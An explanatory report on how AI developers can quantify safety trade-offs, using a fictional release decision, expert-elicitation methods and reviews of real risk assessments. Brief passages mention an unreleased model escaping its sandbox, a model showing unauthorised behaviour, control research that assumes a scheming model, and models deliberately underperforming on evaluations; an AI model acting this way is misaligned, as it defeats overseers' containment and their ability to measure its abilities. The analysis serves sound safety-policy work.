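# Putting numbers on safety trade-offs in AI development decisions

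## The decisions at issue and the numbers they need

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and offer them to customers. A few, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable of their generation. A model that finds flaws in software can help thieves as well as the software's owner, and a model that works alone for hours may do things that nobody asked for. Developers can lower such risks to other people, but doing so takes time or money, or weakens their position relative to rivals. Putting numbers on that trade-off means estimating how likely the harm is and what a lower likelihood is worth, then working out which decision follows.

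### What developers decide, and who decides it

Over a model's life, a developer has to decide whether to start or pause a training run, whether to let its own staff use the finished model, and whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back. It also has to decide how many people and how much computing power to put on safety work.

There were examples of nearly all of these in late 2026. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent at its tasks but also raised worries about unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic delayed pretraining,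 the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety and security projects.

Using a model inside the company is a separate decision from releasing it. Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and now waits 14 days before using any new frontier model to build the next one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. A week earlier, the company had told reporters that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risk, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Developers can also restrict a model rather than release it fully or hold it back. They can sell it only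 to vetted customers, or add filters and lift them for trusted users.

Few people make these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and, based on it, what development or release may proceed.

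Decision-makers may differ in which factors they are allowed to consider. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. If that rule holds in practice, the directors can count lost revenue only to the extent that it leaves the company less able to pursue its mission.

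### Options and criteria before numbers

A fictional developer has a finished model. A severe incident involving it would do $50 billion of harm to other people. The developer has four options.

| Option | Probability of a severe incident in the first year | Cost | Months of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Release now | 2.0% | $0 | 0 |
| B. Release in two months with more safeguards | 1.2% | $150 million | 2 |
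| C. Release now to vetted customers only | 0.9% | $250 million | 1 |
| D. Hold for six months | 0.8% | $600 million | 6 |

The developer had to settle several things before anyone could fill in this table. It had to list the options, because the probability of harm depends on what the developer does with the model. The question "How dangerous is this model?" therefore has at least four answers here. The analysis can also recommend only the options on the list. Exame, relaying a report by the news site Axios, describes a debate at OpenAI and Anthropic over keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories or stopping the training of more advanced ones. A table with rows only for release and delay could not recommend either.

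The first year in the table starts at release, so delaying release doesn't make an option look better just because its year starts later. The case also treats the risk from the developer's internal use of the model as the same under every option, which a real analysis would have to check.

A criterion also depends on whose gains and losses it covers. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, consider a hospital deciding whether to use AI to help read cancer scans. In their illustrative numbers, the AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40. But a clinic that misses a cancer because it used the AI faces reviews and lawsuits, and including those lowers the value to the clinic to about 0.15, so a choice that is good for patients is bad for the clinic. An AI developer may have the opposite incentive, since it collects the revenue from a release while others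 bear much of the harm. The table therefore counts only harm to others in the $50 billion, and a developer that also worries about its own liability should put that in a separate column.

The most common mistake in a list of criteria like this one is double counting. "Delay" and "lost revenue" overlap, because much of what makes delay bad is the revenue it loses. Suppose option B's entire $150 million cost is sales the developer loses by launching two months late. If an analyst adds a column for delay and prices it at $75 million a month, the value of a month's sales, B's total cost comes to $300 million instead of $150 million, and B looks half as efficient as it is.

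In the table, "lead" means whatever a developer would still mind about being late if somebody repaid all its lost revenue. Anthropic gives examples of such losses in its policy, where it argues that responsible developers who fall behind lose their ability to do safety research, and that the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace. Under this definition, option C can lose a month of lead even though nothing ships late, because a developer learns less from a model with few users.

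### Three kinds of number

A probability of harm, such as the 2.0% beside option A in the table, is a factual estimate that people with quite different values could agree on. An exchange rate reflects a decision-maker's preferences. It is how much delay, money or competitive lead they would give up for a stated reduction in risk, for example "We would pay up to $300 million to bring the probability down by one percentage point". A risk threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm that the decision-maker will accept, such as "no release above a 1% chance of a severe incident in the first year".

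The probabilities alone don't determine which option is best, since D has the lowest risk and A the lowest cost. A 1% threshold rules out A and B but leaves both C and D. Choosing between those two requires an exchange rate, because D lowers the risk by another tenth of a percentage point but takes $350 million more and gives up five more months of lead.

People often confuse these. "Two per cent is too high" may mean that the speaker has a limit below 2%, or that the risk could be lowered without giving up much. Only the second claim depends on what must be given up. Treating a threshold as an exchange rate has odd results. Under the 1% limit, going from B's 1.2% to C's 0.9% would be worth any sacrifice, and going from 0.9% to 0.8% would be worth none. A developer may still have good reasons to bind itself to a limit (discussed in later sections), but it should not treat that limit as a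 measure of how much it values safety.

Public statements also blur the three. Beaumont's report quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a threshold. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That statement gives only half of an exchange rate, because it includes the length of the delay but not how much the delay reduced risk.

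### What a choice implies

A developer that never states an exchange rate still acts on one, or at least acts as if it had one. Let *v* be the number of dollars it would give up to lower the probability of a severe incident by one percentage point, and *m* the number of dollars it would give up to keep one month of lead. Moving from A to B lowers the risk by 0.8 points and costs $150 million and two months. A developer that weighs these things consistently and still picks A must therefore have

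0.8*v* ≤ $150 million + 2*m*.

If it places no value on lead, *v* is at most $187.5 million. Comparing every pair of options in the same way gives a range of *v* for each choice.

| Option chosen | Implied value of one percentage point less risk, if lead is worth nothing |
|---|---|
| A | At most $187.5 million |
| B | $187.5 million to $333 million |
| C | $333 million to $3.5 billion |
| D | At least $3.5 billion |

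For comparison, each percentage point of probability of a $50 billion harm adds $500 million in expected harm. A developer that counts harm to others dollar for dollar therefore has *v* = $500 million, and it should choose C if lead is zero.

The developer might reply that it chose A because lead is worth a great deal. That reply is coherent, but it implies a minimum value for lead. Moving from A to C removes 1.1 points of risk, worth $550 million at that rate, but costs $250 million and gives up one month of lead. The developer must therefore value that month at $300 million or more. It cannot consistently accept the table, count other people's losses in full and value a month of lead at $100 million.

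The range also depends on which options the developer really had. If C was unavailable, a choice of B is much less informative, because the top of its range rises from $333 million to $1.125 billion.

A more serious limit on this kind of inference is that an outsider who sees only the choice cannot tell whether the developer puts a low value on safety or has a low estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer that picked A thinks every probability in the table is ten times too high. By its estimates, B removes only 0.08 points, so its choice of A is consistent with a *v* of up to $1.875 billion, well above dollar for dollar. The probability and the exchange rate therefore need separate questions, preferably put to different people. Engineers and security specialists know more about the probability, while whoever answers for the decision should set the exchange rate.

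### A budget for safety

Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrusted AI systems, describes a simple model of how developers make such trade-offs in its 2026 essay *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In this model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of its AI's usefulness for safety, and that amount is its safety budget. It ranks safety measures by how much risk each removes per unit of usefulness lost, then adopts them in that order until the budget runs out.

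In the fictional case, again with lead at zero, moving from A to B removes 0.8 points for $150 million, moving from B to C removes another 0.3 for $100 million, and moving from C to D removes another 0.1 for $350 million. A developer with a budget of $250 million stops at C, and so does one with $500 million, because it still can't afford D.

Someone who wants more safety from this developer can either raise the budget or make safety cheaper. For example, if engineers found a way to vet customers that halved the cost of C to $125 million, a developer with only $150 million to spend would move from B to C without caring any more about safety than before.

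The essay describes two situations that the model fits. In the first, the developer shares the beliefs and values of the person who wants safety, but it has a reason to hurry. For example, a competitor might be a year behind, and it would be a disaster if that competitor caught up. In the second, the developer cares less about safety, but people with some power over it do care. Valuable employees might threaten to quit, and the developer agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost. The employees choose the changes, so they choose the ones that improve safety most within that limit.

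"Safety" and "usefulness" must be defined before either can be measured, and there are several ways to define them. Safety can be the probability that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness the probability that other people cause none. Both are then probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, so they are easy to combine. Usefulness can also mean speed, so that a safeguard might be judged as bad as slowing all the developer's staff and computers by 20%. To compare that slowdown with a fall in risk, the developer also needs a model of how its speed affects the danger, which is the subject of the published models of racing. In research on AI control, Redwood Research defines safety as how well things go if the model is scheming (secretly working towards its own goals) and usefulness as how well they go if it is not. The loss of usefulness from the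 same safeguard could therefore look small or large depending on the definition.

The author acknowledges that the model breaks down when the people pushing for safety misjudge which measures produce it. A developer acting to satisfy people whose beliefs differ from its own will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. If they are employees who have not thought hard about the question, it will choose the measures that appease them most for the money. Outside assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their own audience, so the developer will work on those points. Legislators may require particular safeguards that they chose years ahead, partly because an inspector can verify them.

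A cap on the risk of AI takeover that a developer may impose each year would restore the efficient trade, provided the developer could meet it however it liked. The author thinks such a rule is unlikely to work. He expects developers to impose yearly risks of the order of 10% or 20%, which regulators would find insane if they believed them, so if a developer did show that it was under a legal cap, he would doubt the assessment before he doubted the cap. That forecast is one researcher's opinion, but the mechanism does not depend on it. He considers the cases of outside pressure plausibly more important than the simple ones. In those cases, he would rate a safety measure by its cost and by its political feasibility, meaning how easily outsiders can understand the demand, check compliance and find allies for it.

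This matters for inferring an exchange rate from a real decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, even though it looks like a sacrifice and he wrote of "costly delays". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, notes that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. If a delay pleases investors, staff or Washington enough to offset its cost, it sets no lower bound on what the developer would give up for safety, because that bound depends on the net cost, which outsiders rarely see.

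### Absolute and marginal risk

The probabilities in the table measure absolute risk, which is the risk that the developer's own system poses after safeguards, whatever other developers do. A developer might argue for using marginal risk instead, which is the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. On this argument, turning away a criminal protects nobody if he can get the same help from a rival's model.

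Suppose that three-quarters of the incidents that extra safeguards would prevent in the developer's model would happen through a rival's model instead. Option B then lowers the risk to the world by 0.2 points rather than 0.8. At $500 million a point, that reduction is worth $100 million, which is less than the $150 million B costs. The costs of C and D exceed their benefits by even more. The best option is now A instead of C, although the model and the developer's values are the same.

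So the baseline needs as much care as the probability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several: human performance, the world as it stood in some past year, the developer's previous model, or a competitor's model. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed historical baselines provide consistency but could handicap development, depending on what other actors do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

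Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk in general, partly because it is easier to measure than absolute risk. They worry about measuring it against competitors' models, a practice they found, explicitly or by implication, in the safety frameworks of six developers. They note that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. To make the comparison honestly, a developer must know how capable a rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, and it often knows neither. Some harms grow with the number of people who use a risky model, so a second risky model adds to them even if it is no worse than the first. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. If each developer accepts slightly more risk than the riskiest model on the market poses, the increases accumulate.

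*Marginal Risk is BS*, a 2026 forum post, argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. A reader objected with an example of three developers whose risks are independent and stand at 80% each. If those are chances of causing a catastrophe, the total is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%, so the marginal risk is about a thirty-first of the total. However, the objection depends on very high risks. With three developers at 2% each, the total is 5.9%, and removing one lowers it by 1.9 points, almost all of that developer's absolute risk. At probabilities like those in the fictional case, then, the existence of other dangerous developers is a weak excuse unless the developer can show that the same harm would have come about through somebody else's model.

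Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk of its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Its current policy drops that unilateral commitment, on the grounds that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe. However, if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report without the explicit approval of the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

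## Eliciting the probability of harm

The developer has to get the 2.0% beside option A from people's judgement, because the fictional model is new and incidents that cost $50 billion are too rare to give a usable frequency. Elicitation means drawing out a person's judgement by a fixed procedure, so that others can record it, compare it and combine it with other judgements. The developer first defines the event and splits it into steps, and experts then estimate privately. The main methods differ in what happens next. Some let the experts talk, some only circulate their answers, and one gives them a test.

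### An event that could be checked

If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, they may have different incidents in mind. The developer can prevent this by defining the event precisely enough that an outsider could say afterwards whether it happened. In the fictional case, the definition might be: "Within twelve months of release, criminals carry out a cyberattack that costs people outside the company at least $20 billion, and an independent investigation finds that it would have failed without this model." A real developer would need a similar definition for every other kind of incident it worried about. The clause about the investigation is the weakest part, since investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

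Broad labels for severity cause problems even in careful studies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On their scale, "severe" financial losses ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion, so the fictional $50 billion incident would fit neither category. "Catastrophic" also covered more than a million deaths and damage to democracy across whole civilisations. Saeri, Graham and colleagues acknowledge that two experts could therefore give the same probability while thinking of different events.

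### Splitting the event into steps

Most people have no intuitive sense of the difference between a 1% and a 2% probability, but they may be able to judge the steps that lead to an incident. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) split the risk of misuse into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm caused by each successful attempt. They then break the probability of success down by stage of the attack, until an expert can estimate the probability for each stage.

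The fictional developer can use a shorter chain. One of its experts might answer as follows.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable criminal group gets access and tries | 40% | 40% | 18% | 40% |
| If so, it gets past the safeguards | 25% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| If so, the attack succeeds on this scale | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Product | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened. This matters because a group that can beat the safeguards is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to succeed at the last step. The chain also makes the differences between the options easier to argue about. B and D have stronger safeguards, while C keeps many criminals from getting access.

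But errors multiply along a chain. If the expert overestimates each of the three steps by 50%, the product is about 3.4 times the correct figure. A chain can also leave out routes to the same harm. Criminals might steal the model instead of tricking it, and an expert who answered the whole question at once might have allowed for that without saying so. Murray and colleagues add that experts who estimate very narrow steps may each picture a different attack, so that the combined figures describe no attack that could happen. They therefore don't split a step when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

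The size of the harm also needs an estimate, which should be the mean rather than the most likely value. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the methodology fits a curve with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If an expert gives a minimum of $20 billion, a most likely value of $40 billion and a maximum of $120 billion, the mean is $50 billion, the figure used in the fictional case.

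### Choosing and training the experts

The developer can ask subject specialists or skilled forecasters, but few people are both. Superforecasters have the best records in forecasting tournaments, which mostly cover politics and economics. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They acknowledge that their panel has no record of accurate prediction and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

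That difference doesn't show which group is right, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) provides some evidence. It scores forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and the subject experts 8.6%. Both groups also gave low probabilities to scores that AI systems later reached on several benchmarks, and the superforecasters' probabilities were lower. So a good record on other subjects did not carry over to AI progress. But these questions were few and closely related, and they concerned what AI can do. A forecaster who underestimates progress could still overestimate the harm from it. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events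 happen, is nearly impossible to check for catastrophes because there are too few of them.

Recruitment also adds bias. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 traceable invitations and got 163 completed surveys, and they warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. A developer's own staff may be less worried if they own shares or have spent a year working on the model. The fictional developer therefore picks two of its security engineers, two outside researchers and a forecaster.

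Training for the experts can be short. Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting, then bring in superforecasters to question the experts' reasons during the discussion.

### Private estimates, discussion and second estimates

Their procedure follows the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. In the first stage the experts read the same background material and answer alone, with written reasons. For option A, each would answer four questions in this order:

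1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible probability of the incident?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible probability?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the true value?

The order is meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to put a narrow range around it. Asking for the extremes first makes them think about how the answer could be very low or very high. The last question lets experts choose their own level of confidence, because people are bad at producing a range for a set level such as 90%. An expert might answer 0.5%, 6%, 2% and 80%. The analyst then fits a curve to each expert's answers so that one expert's 80% range can be compared with another's 60% range.

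In the second stage, the facilitator shows the group all the estimates and focuses the discussion on the largest disagreements. An engineer who estimated 0.5% may know of a filter that the others haven't seen, and a researcher who estimated 10% may have bypassed a similar one. The experts then estimate again in private. They don't have to agree or change their numbers, and the analyst combines the second set of estimates.

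IDEA is a variant of Delphi, a method from the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists Delphi's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. In the usual form of Delphi, the experts never meet. They see one another's numbers and reasons without names, then revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity lets a junior analyst's argument count for as much as a director's. But because nobody can ask a follow-up question, misunderstandings take longer to clear up.

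In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts also start with private judgements, but after discussion they agree on one probability distribution for the whole group. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This gives the developer a single answer and the reasons for it, but the result depends heavily on how well the facilitator keeps a senior or stubborn person from pulling the group towards their own view. IDEA's private second round looks safer when the experts' own managers have a stake in the release decision.

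### Weighting experts by a test

All of these methods can treat the experts equally. Roger Cooke's classical model (1991) instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used the model to combine experts' private estimates of future price changes.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. For each test question an expert usually gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These make four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. On 20 questions that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. With *N* questions, shares *s* in the bins and expected shares *p*, the analyst computes

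*T* = 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least that large by chance. That probability is the calibration score. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, and one with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006. Four more surprises out of 20 therefore cut the score by a factor of a hundred.

A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can always include the true value by making the range wide enough. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

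*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 panels. When the comparison also included relying on the top expert alone, Cooke's weights did best in 27 panels. But the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, and it judged them by the formula that produced them.

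Cross-validation is a fairer test. It sets the weights on some of the questions and scores the combined forecast on the rest. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of the questions to set the weights, and performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 panels. The score combines calibration and narrowness, and performance weighting produced ranges that were less well calibrated but much narrower. A developer worried about a rare disaster may prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the truth.

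Calleo reports two other objections, that the weights are sensitive to the choice of test questions and that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest answers don't always earn the best expected score. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions cannot show whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

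Calleo objects that the score treats the test questions as independent. If one unexpected event moves many of the answers together, an expert who missed only that event looks wrong on all of those questions. In his simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the result for any single expert depended on how Calleo modelled the dependence.

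This problem would be hard to avoid in AI. The natural test questions would cover last year's benchmark scores, release dates and numbers of reported attacks, and an expert who misjudged the pace of progress could get all of them wrong for that one reason. A test of 20 questions would also provide almost no evidence of how well an expert judges rare events. If events the expert rates at 1% actually happen 3% of the time, 20 such questions would produce an average of 0.6 events instead of 0.2. The fictional developer therefore has better reason to weight the experts equally.

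### Pooling the five answers

After the second round, the five experts put the probability for option A at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 10%. The developer has to combine these into one number, and the usual rules give different results. The median is the middle answer, 2.0%. The mean is 3.5%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 2.1%. The next table shows how each rule's result changes when one expert changes an answer.

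| Estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 10% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Highest becomes 30% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Lowest becomes 0.005% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.4% |

The argument for the mean is that if the developer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, its own probability should be the average of theirs. Murray and colleagues do much the same with a computer simulation that repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every step from that expert's answers and calculates the risk. Keeping each expert's answers together also avoids mixing one person's view of the attackers with another's view of the safeguards. The choice of rule matters here because a $50 billion harm has an expected cost of $1.75 billion at 3.5% and $1 billion at 2.0%. The mean's drawback is that a single expert's answer of 10% accounts for more than half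 of the total.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who disagree by multiples, as people do about rare events. It treats the gap between 1% and 2% as roughly equal to the gap between 2% and 4%. It also gives the same result whether the analyst pools the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. If a test result halves every expert's odds, the pooled odds halve too. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the order changes the result, though only slightly at these low probabilities (1.78% against 1.81%). The geometric mean's serious weakness is that one expert who answers zero brings the pooled figure to zero.

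The table uses the median, 2.0%, because no expert can move it by exaggerating, which matters when the experts know which answer would delay the release. The median does depend on the middle expert, and it would be 3% if that expert said 3%. It also doesn't reflect how high the highest estimate is, and the expert who gave that estimate may know something the others don't. The developer should keep all five answers and check later whether the decision would be the same at 3.5%.

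### What elicitation has produced for AI

The most detailed application is to cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They first estimated the yearly losses without AI. Then they chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test whether a model can break into computer systems or find flaws in real software. For each task, experts estimated how each part of the attack would change if that were the hardest task a model could reliably solve. A developer can then use a new model's score to estimate the risk without consulting the experts again, at least until models can solve tasks harder than those chosen.

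Eliciting these estimates takes a lot of work. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, had ten quantities and five levels of ability, so each expert made 50 estimates and then revised them. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only the ransomware scenario, and a language model playing five different security experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. Where the humans and the model answered the same questions, their probabilities differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model's answers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's, and nobody knows whose estimates are closer to the truth.

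The human experts' ranges were not very informative either. An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's has reason to be less certain and to give a wider range. But the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38, and it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure one-third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline.

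In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. In one check, they gave a reviewer a scenario with three of its twelve probabilities falsified, and he objected to all three. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they had warned him that some values might be false, and he called an estimate they had raised from 50% to 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%.

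Two limits in the methodology matter especially for a case like the fictional one. The three-point estimates describe uncertainty about an average, so they probably understate the risk when most of the expected harm comes from a few enormous incidents. Every estimate also depends on the benchmark having measured the model's real ability. If the testers failed to elicit that ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, all the estimates are too low, and consulting more experts would not correct this.

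The 272-expert study was much broader and less detailed. Saeri and colleagues held three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how likely each was in the next five years. Before revising their answers, they saw the distribution of the group's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and the researchers took the mean of their ratings.

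The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The highest estimate, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%. It fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards. The study left those safeguards undefined to avoid anchoring the experts, who may have imagined quite different ones. The paper describes the numbers as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so using the mean probably raised the results, as it does for option A.

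A developer could not copy these figures into its own table. The 21.5% figure is about 4.7% a year if spread evenly over five years, but it covers every AI system in the world and uses a different threshold of harm. The study is more useful for deciding which incidents to ask about separately.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic skipped most of these steps when it assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe by that route was very low. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant automated tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the survey in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial survey question was whether the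 model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Even a unanimous result would therefore not have shown that the probability was very low. METR recommends adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

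Five employees at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. A clearer definition of the event might have prevented the confusion about the threshold. The follow-up created another problem. Because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, their revisions could lower the estimate but hardly raise it. In IDEA, everyone hears the arguments and revises, so the estimate can move either way. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. However, one of the five never directly said that the model fell short, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one.

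The survey was also presented to employees as one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a tier of Anthropic's policy with stricter safeguards, and one of its headings referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought that this could have nudged employees towards low answers. It also doubted that they could judge such a question well, because of its own 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster.

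Perhaps the most serious problem was choosing full automation of AI research as the event. METR points out that AI could speed up this research enormously while people still set its direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. That record of public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it made no redactions.)

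## Eliciting what a lower risk is worth in delay, money or lead

Choosing between options C and D requires an exchange rate between risk and delay, money or lead, as well as the experts' probabilities. In the fictional case, three executives who will answer for the release have to state that rate. Some people refuse to trade safety for anything, but suppose these three are willing to try.

### Four ways to ask

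The simplest method is direct matching. An analyst asks, "How many months of lead would you give up to bring the probability of the incident down from 2% to 1%?", and the answer is an exchange rate between lead and risk. The question is quick to ask but harder to answer, because the executive has to produce a number with nothing to compare it to. The analyst also has to assume that the same rate applies to other reductions, so that going from 1% to zero is worth as much as going from 2% to 1%. That is reasonable for someone who cares about expected harm, but an executive who badly wants to be able to call the model safe might give up more lead for the last percentage point.

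Decision analysts use a more structured version called the trade-off procedure, which Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) describe in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. The analyst describes two imaginary options that differ on only two criteria, and the decision-maker adjusts one figure until the options are equally good. An analyst might ask an executive, "Both releases lose six months of lead. One costs nothing and has a 2.0% risk. The other costs $600 million. How low would its risk have to be for you to have no preference between them?" An answer of 1.28% means the executive considers a risk reduction of 0.72 percentage points to be worth $600 million. Three criteria need two such questions. Sun and colleagues gave paid volunteers an online questionnaire with two problems about choosing a flat, and it took them about 17 minutes on average. But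 68 of the 404 people who finished it gave values outside the permitted range or kept repeating the same value, so the researchers discarded their answers.

Swing weighting is the usual way to set weights in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), which scores options on several criteria and combines the scores. It starts from an imaginary release with the worst figure in the table on every criterion: a 2.0% risk, a cost of $600 million and six months of lost lead. The analyst asks, "If you could move one of these to its best level, which would you choose?" That move, or swing, scores 100. If the choice is risk, the analyst then asks, "If going from 2.0% to 0.8% is worth 100, what is saving the whole $600 million worth?" and does the same for lead. Each criterion's share of the total score is its swing weight. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*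 (2024), guidance for British officials, recommends allowing at least half a day for a meeting on scores and weights, unless the case is very simple.

In its basic form, swing weighting assumes every month of lead is worth the same. If a rival will probably launch in month four, losing the fourth month could be much worse than losing the first. The analyst can check by asking whether losing the first three months would be as bad as losing the next three. The method also assumes a month is worth the same whether the risk is 2.0% or 0.8%. Sun and colleagues tested this kind of assumption by changing the third criterion in both options and asking whether people still had no preference.

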